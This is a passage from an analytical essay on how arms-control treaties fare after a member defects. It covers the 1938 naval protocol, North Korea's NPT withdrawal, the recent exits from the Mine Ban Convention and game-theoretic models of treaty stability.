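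American officials considered Article 26 instead, since it needed only a change of circumstances. Davis favoured it, but the US Navy wanted Article 25. Moffat noted in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* that Article 26 would release a party only from its building programme for that year, whereas Article 25 would lift the limits on ship size until the treaty expired. Although legally safer, Article 26 was therefore of little use to a government that wanted larger battleships.

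The Americans gave way in mid-March. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull suggested telling the other parties that Japan's silence left "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain gave similar reasons when it invoked the clause at the end of March, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. Britain also wrote that the extent of its departure would depend on the consultations, although Article 25 called for precise details in advance.

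The inference was correct, but the three parties would have drawn it even if Japan had been keeping within the limits and had refused to answer out of pride or a general preference for secrecy. This problem will often arise when a clause depends on what a former member is doing, because the remaining parties lose the right to inspect or question that country when it leaves. Britain, the United States and France avoided a legal dispute only because all three were willing to accept the reports.

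### Choosing the new limit

The consultations began on 12 April 1938 with a disagreement about whether to set any limit. In March Hull had written that the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of fixing one during the life of the treaty. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British wanted a limit, even a high one. They had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and would have to tell both countries what they planned to build. The French feared that without a limit the other navies of continental Europe would start building larger ships, and later larger vessels of other types.

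On 3 May the United States agreed to a limit of 45,000 tons, which Hull called the lowest figure it could accept, and to keep the existing 16-inch limit on guns. When the British pressed for a lower figure, Hull told them to choose between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for each party. He added that the United States had agreed to a limit largely because of Britain's arguments.

The three powers signed a protocol on 30 June 1938, three months after the notices. Duff Cooper, First Lord of the Admiralty, told parliament that day that the new tonnage limit was higher than Britain had wanted (Hansard, 30 June 1938). Britain intended "for the present" to build nothing above 40,000 tons and hoped the other European powers would do the same. France would stay at 35,000 tons unless a continental power exceeded that size, according to *NEW BATTLESHIPS* (Papers Past).

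Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain on the same day, and the Soviet Union did so within a week, as the Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938) reported. Italy joined in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

### *Yamato* and the ships of the three powers

The new limit was close to the rumoured size of Japan's ships but far below their actual size. *Yamato* and its sister ship *Musashi* displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. The table lists the battleships that Japan and the three powers began between 1935 and the outbreak of war in Europe in September 1939. Figures for the three powers are the intended sizes, which some finished ships slightly exceeded.

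| Country | Ships and year begun | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Yamato* (1937), *Musashi* (1938) | Over 60,000 | 18.1 inches |
| Britain | Five of the *King George V* class (1937) | 35,000 | 14 inches |
| Britain | *Lion*, *Temeraire* (1939) | 40,000 | 16 inches |
| United States | *North Carolina* (1937), *Washington* (1938), *South Dakota*, *Massachusetts* (1939) | 35,000 | 16 inches |
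| France | *Richelieu* (1935), *Jean Bart* (1936), *Clemenceau* (1939) | 35,000 | 15 inches |

Britain had argued for the lowest possible limit, yet of the three countries, only Britain began building battleships above the old limit before the war. It started two and finished neither. The United States ordered its first 45,000-ton battleships, the *Iowa* class, in the summer of 1939 but did not lay a keel until June 1940. By then the war had ended the system in Europe, since Article 24 allowed a country at war to suspend its obligations.

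### Restraint, or a race in legal form

Much of this record looks like an arms race, with the treaty terms adjusted afterwards to match. Britain had approved a schedule of ten new battleships even before the treaty was signed, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website, and nothing in the treaty limited that number. In May 1938, while American diplomats were negotiating the new limit, Congress enlarged the authorised American fleet by about a fifth. The 45,000-ton figure came from what Hull called a "careful study of our needs", so at first it cannot have kept the United States from building anything it wanted.

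The parallel agreements were also weaker than they looked. Germany declared the *Bismarck* as a 35,000-ton ship, but it displaced about 41,000 tons, and Italy's newest battleships displaced about 40,000. The exchange of information depended on honest reporting, and France was holding to 35,000 tons without knowing that two of its neighbours had already broken its condition for doing so.

In their protocol, the three powers raised only the maximum size of battleships, although the US Navy had wanted to lift the limits on every type of ship. The other limits still affected designs. Britain built the *Fiji* class of cruisers, begun in 1938, to fit within 8,000 tons, although its previous large cruisers had been over 9,000. It designed its new aircraft carriers for the limit of 23,000 tons. The raised limit on battleships might have begun to constrain the United States too, since it planned ships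 of about 60,000 tons after war began in Europe.

The consultations also changed American policy. The United States had ruled out any upper limit in March but accepted one in May, mainly to help Britain and France with their European neighbours. This probably would not have happened if each country had just announced that the treaty no longer bound it, as the NATO members did with the CFE Treaty in 2023. The three-month wait gave the British and French time to argue their case, and they had reason to expect an answer because the treaty required the parties to consult.

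The release clauses therefore did little to slow battleship building, but they helped preserve the other limits and the exchange of information among the three countries for about two years. That was a short test, and in some respects an easy one, because the three governments were friendly, none of them feared the others' ships, and an ocean separated two of them from Japan.

### What Japan gained and lost

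Japan gained the right to build ships of any size in secret, and the secrecy worked. In December 1936 Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported that naval attachés thought 50,000-ton battleships were possible, but eighteen months later the three powers chose a limit below 50,000 tons. Japan also gained time, beginning *Yamato* more than two and a half years before the United States began the first *Iowa*. Japanese planners had counted on a further advantage, because an American ship of similar size would have been too wide for the Panama Canal.

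By leaving, Japan lost the figures the other navies had been sending it, which it probably didn't need. It also lost an American and British promise not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. That promise had protected Japan from nearby enemy bases, and it expired with the Washington Treaty.

The ratio was a larger loss. Japanese naval officers resented being held to three-fifths of the American fleet, but the same rule stopped the United States from using its much larger industry to build further ahead. Once the ratio ended, Japan could not keep up. Between 1941 and 1944, the United States commissioned ten new battleships and Japan commissioned two. Much of that gap came from war, including the one Japan began in 1941, but the old ratio would have entitled Japan to six ships for every ten American ones.

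## Two weapons bans after a defection: nuclear weapons and landmines

After Japan left the naval treaties, the remaining powers could raise their limit on battleships and keep their other limits. Members of a treaty that bans a weapon outright cannot relax it partially in this way, because a state that builds a single bomb or lays a single mine has broken the ban. That could make their restraint more fragile. But many members never wanted the weapon, so they give up nothing by observing the ban after another state stops.

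North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and no other party has followed. By contrast, five European states left the Mine Ban Convention between the end of 2025 and February 2026.

### North Korea's breach and withdrawal

The NPT, in force since 1970, lets five states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts safeguards, which are checks on its nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

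North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply two reactors, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). It signed a safeguards agreement only in April 1992, and inspectors soon found that its declared inventory did not match their measurements. They concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, as Bunn and Timerbaev recount. North Korea refused to let them take samples at two waste sites. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in early 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty.

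North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, after opening talks with the United States. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The IAEA verified the freeze but never managed to verify North Korea's original declaration. The deal broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly developing uranium enrichment and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. It gave an assurance, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons "at this stage", and it tested one in October 2006.

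North Korea broke the treaty, then left it, and later tested a nuclear weapon. The U.S. Department of State finds that North Korea was violating both its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and its duty to accept safeguards when it announced its withdrawal.

### A withdrawal that nobody confirmed

Like the CFE Treaty, Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw over a threat to its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice, with reasons, to the other parties and the UN Security Council. *NPT Withdrawal* explains that the drafters wanted the Council to have time to deal with any withdrawal that threatened peace. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, so its withdrawal would take effect on 11 January 2003, leaving the Council one day to respond.

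*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that most governments assumed the withdrawal would take effect on 10 April, three months after the announcement. The American broadcaster VOA reported that Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty when the three months ended, because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty never settled whether North Korea had left. At their review conference in 2005, the chair put North Korea's nameplate to one side. UN documents continued to list the country as a party, with a note that its status was uncertain. The International Peace Institute suggests that the parties left the matter vague partly so that, if North Korea came back, there would be no official precedent for leaving. It also suggests that formally acknowledging the withdrawal would have forced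 them to choose between punishing a state for using a right that Article X gives it and doing nothing, which would have shown other states that they could prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave.

The unclear status of North Korea's 2003 withdrawal notice has been useful to the country's critics. The United States maintains that North Korea still has safeguards obligations either way. This uncertainty has not changed what the remaining parties owe each other. The treaty had 188 members before the withdrawal, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number as 191.

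### Why Japan and South Korea kept the ban

Of all the remaining parties, Japan and South Korea had the most to fear from a North Korean bomb. Du Preez and Potter predicted in April 2003 that neither would change its nuclear policy soon, because the United States protected both with its nuclear weapons. They were less confident about what would happen if North Korea tested a weapon, and thought Japan might then develop some nuclear capability. North Korea tested weapons in 2006 and 2009, but Japan remained without nuclear weapons.

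Their explanation is plausible, though it is a forecast rather than a record of what the two governments later thought. The American guarantee gives Japan and South Korea much of what a bomb of their own would, so they give up less under the ban than it appears. They would also risk losing that guarantee if they left. In the 1980s American pressure had ended early nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, so Seoul had good reason to expect that a new attempt would endanger the alliance.

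Inspections probably helped too. Japan and South Korea both have large nuclear industries and a difficult history with each other. As long as both remain in the treaty, the IAEA checks that neither is diverting material to weapons. If Japan left, for example, it would give South Korea a reason to follow and would lose the assurance that South Korea wasn't diverting material.

South Korean public opinion is the main evidence against an optimistic reading. Polls in recent years have regularly found clear majorities in favour of the country having its own nuclear weapons, so many South Koreans evidently do not think the American guarantee is enough. But poll respondents do not face the sanctions and quarrel with Washington that the government would face if it built them. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, South Korea's delegate reaffirmed the country's commitment to the complete denuclearisation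 of the peninsula.

### What North Korea paid

North Korea faced very few consequences for the withdrawal itself. In February 2003, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. The United States and others sought a Council statement, but China and Russia blocked it, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. On 9 April, the day before the three-month notice period ended, the Council's president told reporters that its members had "expressed their concern".

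The Council imposed sanctions only after the nuclear test, three and a half years later. Resolution 1718 of October 2006 condemned the test and placed embargoes on some goods and equipment. After the second test, in May 2009, the Council imposed further sanctions through Resolution 1874. North Korea had also lost the fuel oil and the two reactors it was due to receive under the Agreed Framework. The damage from sanctions is hard to quantify because the country was already in a severe economic crisis when it left the treaty.

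North Korea also recovered some of these losses. In 2007 it closed its nuclear facilities and began to dismantle them in return for large amounts of fuel oil and the release of money frozen in a Macao bank. The United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2008. North Korea could even bargain with its NPT membership, since it had promised to return to the treaty as part of a 2005 deal. By the middle of 2009 it had restarted its nuclear programme and tested another nuclear device.

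The Council imposed sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace by any state, whatever treaties it has signed, so it did not need the NPT to act. But the treaty probably made agreement easier. IAEA inspectors had documented North Korea's breach, and the agency had an established way to report it. Resolution 1718 also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, which would have meant little if the other members had abandoned the treaty. If Japan and South Korea had built their own bombs, the Council would have faced three new nuclear powers, two of them American allies, and China could easily have argued against punishing only North Korea.

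Unlike North Korea, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Du Preez and Potter call the international reaction "muted and ineffectual" and point out that neither state was breaking a treaty. Most NPT members soon accepted the situation in practice and cooperated with both countries. This fits the view that breaking a promise draws a heavier penalty than never making one. However, North Korea was also far poorer and more isolated than India, so other countries had much less to lose by punishing it.

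Russia has since moved closer to North Korea. The two signed a partnership treaty in June 2024 that provides for cooperation in peaceful nuclear energy, and the U.S. Department of State warns that such cooperation could conflict with Russia's NPT obligations. At the 2026 review conference, the chair dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). South Korea's delegate regretted that the draft no longer contained "even a simple message" on the subject. The remaining parties still forgo nuclear weapons, but they are no longer united in penalizing North Korea for having them.

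### Iran in late 2026

The 2026 conference instead failed because the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and Iran refused it. Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Such a document would not have changed any state's legal obligations, so the failure is a sign of political strain rather than collapse.

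Iran is still a party, but it largely stopped cooperating with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA has had no access to key facilities since then, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A second war began in February 2026. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed several rounds of sanctions.

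Iranian lawmakers have drafted bills to leave the NPT. One lawmaker, Ebrahim Rezaei, argued that the treaty had brought Iran "no benefit" and had not protected it from attack (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы* reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for the government to consider withdrawal, and that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's security committee said parliament would pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided (TASS, *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). The foreign ministry replied that there was no such decision and that Iran was meeting its obligations as a member (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*). The IAEA board disagrees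 that Iran is meeting its obligations.

Iranian advocates of withdrawal can point out that two states bombed Iran while it was in the treaty, whereas nobody has attacked North Korea since it left. The comparison is imperfect, because North Korea had a large artillery force aimed at Seoul long before it had a bomb. But it may still matter to Iran's leaders because, unlike Japan and South Korea, Iran has no powerful ally to protect it if it stays in the treaty.

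### Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, acquire or stockpile antipersonnel mines, and requires them to clear mined land. Russia never joined, so it did not violate the convention when it laid mines across Ukraine, which had joined.

On 17 July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention because of Russia's use of mines. Roman Kostenko, a senior Ukrainian lawmaker, argued that Ukraine could not remain bound by rules that did not restrict its enemy, according to Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*.

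The legal case against Ukraine's suspension is strong. The convention has no clause on suspension. Article 20 lets a member withdraw on six months' notice, but if the member is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. Kolb points out for the Lieber Institute that the same delay applies if Ukraine bases its suspension on this right to withdraw. The suspension would then begin only after the fighting, when Ukraine no longer needed mines.

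Under general treaty law, Ukraine has only one serious argument, a fundamental change of circumstances, which it apparently invoked. Kolb thinks the argument is uncertain but not hopeless. Ukraine may have accepted the ban on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight a mine-laying state at a disadvantage, and the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have foreseen it. Against the argument, members promise "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, which is hard to square with an exception for war. Ukraine also knew when it joined that Russia, its largest neighbour, had not joined.

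Switzerland and a handful of other states objected to Ukraine's announcement that it was suspending the landmine convention. Switzerland condemned Russia's war and its use of mines "in the strongest possible terms" but held that the announcement had no legal effect. In December 2025 the members' assembly also concluded that the convention does not allow suspension. It asked Ukraine to keep working with the other members "as a State Party" and imposed no penalty.

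Ukraine has continued to acquire, make and use new antipersonnel mines, including types that drones deliver, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), published in November. Human Rights Watch helped to found the campaign for the ban and is not neutral, but Ukraine is open about its position. The other members have kept their legal claim on Ukraine without changing what it does, much as NATO's members did with Russia under the CFE Treaty after 2007, although this time most of them sympathise with the violator.

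### Five lawful exits

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were at peace, so they could leave on six months' notice. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* describes their withdrawals as the first in the convention's history. The table gives the dates from UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* and the plans that Human Rights Watch reported in November 2026.

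| Country | Withdrawal took effect | Antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | End of 2025 | No plans listed |
| Latvia | End of 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | Appears to be producing or developing them |

Given the six-month notice period, Lithuania and Finland must have given notice shortly before Ukraine announced its suspension, so they were not copying its legal step, although they had watched its war closely. According to UNN, Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that almost three million antipersonnel mines had slowed the Russian advance at the start of the invasion. If her figure is right, Ukraine was breaking the convention on an enormous scale three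 years before it announced its suspension. She added that a war would bring mines to Polish soil in any case, and that the only question was whether Poland would have some too.

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the country would be able to mine its border within 48 hours of a threat, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mail.ru's *СМИ*. Poland has not announced that it has done so. The government also plans to produce mines and perhaps export them to Ukraine, which could not lawfully accept them while it remains bound by the convention.

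Article 20 may have encouraged these countries to leave early. It was meant to stop a state from abandoning the ban once fighting starts, when the temptation is greatest. But a government that fears an invasion can see what happened to Ukraine and conclude that it must leave while still at peace.

The convention has survived the departures. Human Rights Watch counts 162 members and lists no exits beyond these five. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and 2026, so the net loss is two. Of the members, 157 report that they hold no stockpile. Most of them probably give up little by going without mines, since they face no invasion that mines would help to stop.

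### Exposure to the threat

The departures closely match exposure, meaning the danger a remaining party faces because it accepts a limit that its adversary does not. Five of the six European NATO members that have a land border with Russia left, and no member without such a border has left.

The sixth, Norway, is still a party, which shows that a NATO member can border Russia and keep the landmine ban. Norway may have less use for minefields than Poland or the Baltic states because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, but that is a guess about its motives.

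Lebanon is a harder case for the theory. It joined the convention on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, although its neighbour Israel is not a member. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), Lebanese governments had said for some twenty years that they supported the ban but could not join because of the security situation. Lebanon has also long had mines on its own land, and these and other explosive remnants killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024. Its government may expect mines to do more harm to Lebanese civilians than to an invading army. Exposure to a neighbour outside the treaty therefore seems to push a state out only if the state believes that the banned weapon would help.

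Japan and South Korea, by contrast, have stayed in the NPT despite being exposed to a nuclear-armed neighbour. Their alliances with the United States cannot be the whole explanation, because all five states that left the mine ban are also US allies. But the American guarantee is a closer substitute for a bomb than for a minefield. The United States threatens an attacker with nuclear retaliation, while mines are meant to delay an invading army in the first days of a war, before allied troops can arrive. Leaving the mine ban also carried little penalty, since the five states met criticism but no sanctions, and none of them left alone.

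South Korea keeps the nuclear ban but never joined the Mine Ban Convention, and Human Rights Watch lists it among the states that appear to be producing or developing antipersonnel mines. The threat from North Korea is the same in both cases, but South Korea has an ally that supplies a nuclear deterrent and would object if it built its own bomb. It has no good substitute for mines and little reason to fear anyone's reaction to them.

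## When it pays the remaining parties to keep their limits

South Korea's different choices on nuclear weapons and landmines show that what a state will give up depends on how many other states hold back, how much it gains from their restraint, and how much it loses by its own, as well as on the danger it faces. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in cartels and pollution treaties, and their results apply only partly to arms treaties.

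### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Schelling (1973) analysed choices between accepting a restraint and ignoring it, starting with a prisoner's dilemma for many players. Each player does better by ignoring the restraint, whatever the others do, but gains when others observe it. Schelling used k for the smallest number of players who, by restraining themselves, are better off than if nobody did. A group of k or more gains from its restraint, "though resentful of the free riders", who gain even more.

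If k, the smallest number of parties that can gain by restraint, equals the whole membership, a single defection makes restraint pointless for everyone. If k is smaller, the others can carry on and still benefit. Their benefit depends a good deal on whether outsiders can undo what the group achieves. In Schelling's example of a whaling ration, no number of restrained whalers can gain by holding back if enough ships outside the scheme hunt without limit. By contrast, shipowners who pay for a lighthouse get the same light however many others use it for free.

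If a treaty limits battleships, one large fleet outside it can cancel much of the benefit of keeping the limit. Open Skies flights over Georgia and Bosnia don't have this problem. When Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, the remaining members lost access to the territory most of them wanted to see, but photographs of Georgia and Bosnia were still as useful as before.

A group larger than k can still fall apart. Its members are better off than they would be with no group, but each might do even better if it left while the others kept their limits.

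### Testing whether a member would leave

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, devised a test for this problem. They imagined an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and sell less in order to raise the price. The firms outside get the higher price without cutting their own sales, so they always earn more than the members. The cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining.

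A member considering leaving the cartel must allow for the fall in price that its departure would cause. When there are only a few firms, this fall can outweigh the gain from leaving. The economists proved that a stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite, but it may be small. In their worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, no matter how many more firms are in the industry.

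In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied this question for pollution treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. He concluded that they can achieve little when many countries share the resource. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through a version of his model with ten identical countries. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts, while all ten benefit from them, and the treaty's members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group.

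| Countries in the treaty | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

With all ten countries in the treaty, each earns 20,000, but a country that leaves the other nine earns 32,600. Members continue to gain by leaving until only three remain. Each of the three earns 4,600 and would earn the same outside a treaty of two, so none gains by leaving. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The three countries secure only about 12 per cent of the gain that all ten could have achieved. Schelling's k is two here because two members are already slightly better off than they would be without a treaty.

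Each of the three parties stays because, if it left, the other two would cut their pollution by less and it would suffer from the extra pollution. The other two need no special threat, since smaller cuts are in their own interest once the group has shrunk. In a large group, this reaction is too weak to deter anyone from leaving.

The figure of three members depends on the formulas used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, the stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that even 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, while on others three cannot.

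### Where arms differ from pollution

A country that stays out of a pollution treaty saves money at the members' expense, but it does not become better able to invade them. A state that leaves an arms treaty may be dangerous to some members and of no concern to others. It therefore matters which state left and which members are its neighbors, whereas the cartel and pollution models assume identical members, so only the number of members matters.

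Schelling set such cases aside but briefly described one. People sit in a line, each with a 60-watt lamp, and each needs 100 watts to read. A neighbour's lamp gives half as much useful light as one's own. Anyone with two neighbours has 120 watts, but the people at the ends have only 90, so they switch off their lamps. Their neighbours then have too little light and switch off theirs, and so on until the whole line is dark. If the same people sat in a circle, everyone would have two neighbours and all the lamps would stay on.

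One state's arms restraint can also be worth more to some treaty partners than to others, unlike a cut in carbon emissions, which helps all other countries. If Poland decides not to buy more tanks, Belarus may feel safer, but Germany would need Polish help in a war with Russia and would probably prefer Poland to buy them.

A state can also lose more by leaving an arms treaty than by leaving a pollution treaty. In the FAO example, the country that leaves still benefits from most of the other nine countries' cuts. A state that leaves an arms treaty and rearms may lead its neighbours to rearm too. Schelling noted that a person may want to carry a weapon if everyone else does but not if nobody else does, and he wondered whether the same applies to nuclear weapons. If it does, restraint can survive a defection as long as enough states remain unarmed. He added that much depends on whether people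 can see each other's weapons, and that reliable checks could help even where a ban is impossible.

### A simple model of staying or leaving

The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from any of these works. After a defection, m parties are still in the treaty. For each of them, b is the value of one other member's restraint, which it loses if it leaves. The cost of observing its own limit is c, and d is its exposure, the danger of being limited while the defector is not. A party stays if:

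(m − 1)b ≥ c + d

The left side is what the party gets from the other members, and the right side is its burden. Suppose five parties remain and b and c are both 1. In group A, the parties' exposures are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In group B, they are 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4. The table shows the most exposed party in each round.

| Parties left | Value of the others' restraint | Group A: heaviest burden | Group A: result | Group B: heaviest burden | Group B: result |
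|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Leaves | 1 + 4 = 5 | Leaves |
| 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Leaves | 1 + 3 = 4 | Leaves |
| 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Leaves | 1 + 0 = 1 | All three stay |
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Leaves | | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Leaves | | |

Group A loses its members one by one until nobody is left, while Group B loses two and keeps a stable core of three. In both groups, the party with an exposure of 3 would have stayed in a treaty with five members, because the benefit of 4 just matches its burden. It leaves only because the most exposed party has already left.

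How the danger is distributed matters more than its total. The exposures in group A add up to 10. If that total were split evenly, each of the five parties would have an exposure of 2 and a burden of 3, and all five would stay.

A little help for the right party can therefore save the whole treaty. If an ally's guarantee reduced the highest exposure in group A from 4 to 3, no party would leave. The American guarantee probably has this effect on Japan and South Korea. Money could also work, because the party with no exposure is 3 units better off in a treaty of five than outside it. It could pay 1 unit to the most exposed party and still gain.

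To see that this payment is worthwhile, the state would have to look at least two departures ahead. After one departure it would still be 2 units better off inside the treaty, the same as if it had paid, but after two it would be only 1 unit better off. The usual test of stability assumes less foresight. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) explains that a state in this test considers only its own move and the immediate adjustment to it, while in "farsighted" versions it considers the whole chain of reactions.

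The model often overstates what a party loses by leaving, because it assumes that a leaver loses the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Members can withhold data, inspections and flights from a single state, but a leaver often still benefits from their ceilings. Russia kept whatever benefit NATO's tank ceilings gave it for almost sixteen years after it suspended its own. If a leaver lost only a third of the benefit, even the core of three in group B would dissolve, because each party would be giving up 1 unit to keep two-thirds of a unit.

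### Slack and alliances

When a treaty leaves a state a lot of slack, c is close to zero. If c falls from 1 to 0 in group A, all five parties stay, including the one with an exposure of 4. Slack usually reduces exposure too, because a limit can hardly endanger a state that would not exceed it anyway.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warned against reading too much into compliance with easy treaties. They compared such treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler pieces. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut, but even threatening to return to them permanently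 cannot support a cut of much more than 37 per cent.

They counted the CFE Treaty among the deeper arms agreements because it cut conventional forces sharply, but they doubted that it was as deep as it looked, since the political system that had built up the Soviet forces no longer existed. If they are right, Russia and its neighbours would have made many of the cuts anyway, and both sides had room to spare under the treaty's limits almost from the start.

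Between allies that do not fear each other, b is also close to zero. The left side of the formula is then close to zero however many parties remain, so a state stays only if the treaty places almost no burden on it. Allies with a lot of slack and little exposure can keep such limits for years, as NATO's members did, but the limits are worth little to them. A Dutch agreement not to buy more tanks does not make Belgium safer, and a modest new burden is enough to make both governments stop keeping their limits. Where one ally's weapons help to defend another, b is negative and each would rather release the other from its limit.

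A low b also changes how a treaty ends. In group A, each departure causes the next because the members value each other's restraint. If members don't value each other's restraint, each can decide whether to stay without considering how many others remain, and allies that face the same new cost will tend to leave at about the same time.

States that fear each other gain the most from mutual restraint, but they also find it hardest to maintain. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had more to gain from each other's CFE ceilings than Belgium and the Netherlands did, both exceeded their own.

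### The five treaties compared

The slack and exposure entries in this table are judgements rather than measurements. Japan never joined the naval treaty of 1936 and Russia never joined the Mine Ban Convention, so exposure in those rows means exposure to a state outside the treaty.

| Treaty | Type of obligation | Slack | Exposure | Leakage | Release clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
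| CFE Treaty | Indivisible ceilings; divisible data and inspections | Large for NATO | High for Russia's neighbours from 2022 | Suspected, through Belarus | None | Most parties kept the ceilings for almost 16 years after Russia's suspension; 26 of the 29 suspended in 2023–25 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Divisible flights; quotas need consensus | No ceilings | Low | Feared by Russia, through US allies; unproven | None | 32 parties remain and many still fly |
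| London Naval Treaty, 1936 | Indivisible limits on ships; divisible information | Little | Moderate; Japan was a rival but far away | None known | Several; parties used one in 1938 | Higher battleship limit; other limits lasted until the war |
| NPT | Indivisible ban | Large for most | High for Japan and South Korea, but reduced by the US guarantee | None known | None | No party has followed North Korea out |
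| Mine Ban Convention | Indivisible ban | Large for most, little for Russia's neighbours | High for Russia's neighbours | None known | None | Five left, Ukraine suspended, 162 members remain |

The mine ban is closest to group B, since its most exposed members left and a large core that faces no comparable danger stayed. The NPT is more like group A with a guarantee for the most exposed parties. Open Skies requires so little of its members that even a small benefit is enough to keep them.

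In the naval case, the release clause let the exposed parties reduce their burden without leaving the treaty. Similarly, in the pollution model, the remaining members do less after a departure but do not stop altogether. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that a withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so they can keep cooperating. Britain, France and the United States did something similar in 1938. The CFE parties never revised their ceilings after Russia stopped observing them, so they had to choose between keeping the original ceilings and having none.

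### Where the model fails

The CFE Treaty is a poor fit for the model, under which the most exposed parties should leave first. Bulgaria sent the first notice, and Poland, which borders both Russia and Belarus, sent its own seven months later. Ukraine, the most exposed of all, stopped implementing the treaty in 2022 but has never given notice. NATO's members made the decision together, so the order of their notices mostly reflects how long each government's procedures took.

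The model's timing is also wrong. Exposure rose sharply in February 2022, but the allies dropped their ceilings only when Russia formally withdrew, and the withdrawal barely changed any of the quantities in the formula. Even if b was so low by then that any small cost would have been enough, that would not explain why the allies acted in November 2023 and not a year earlier.

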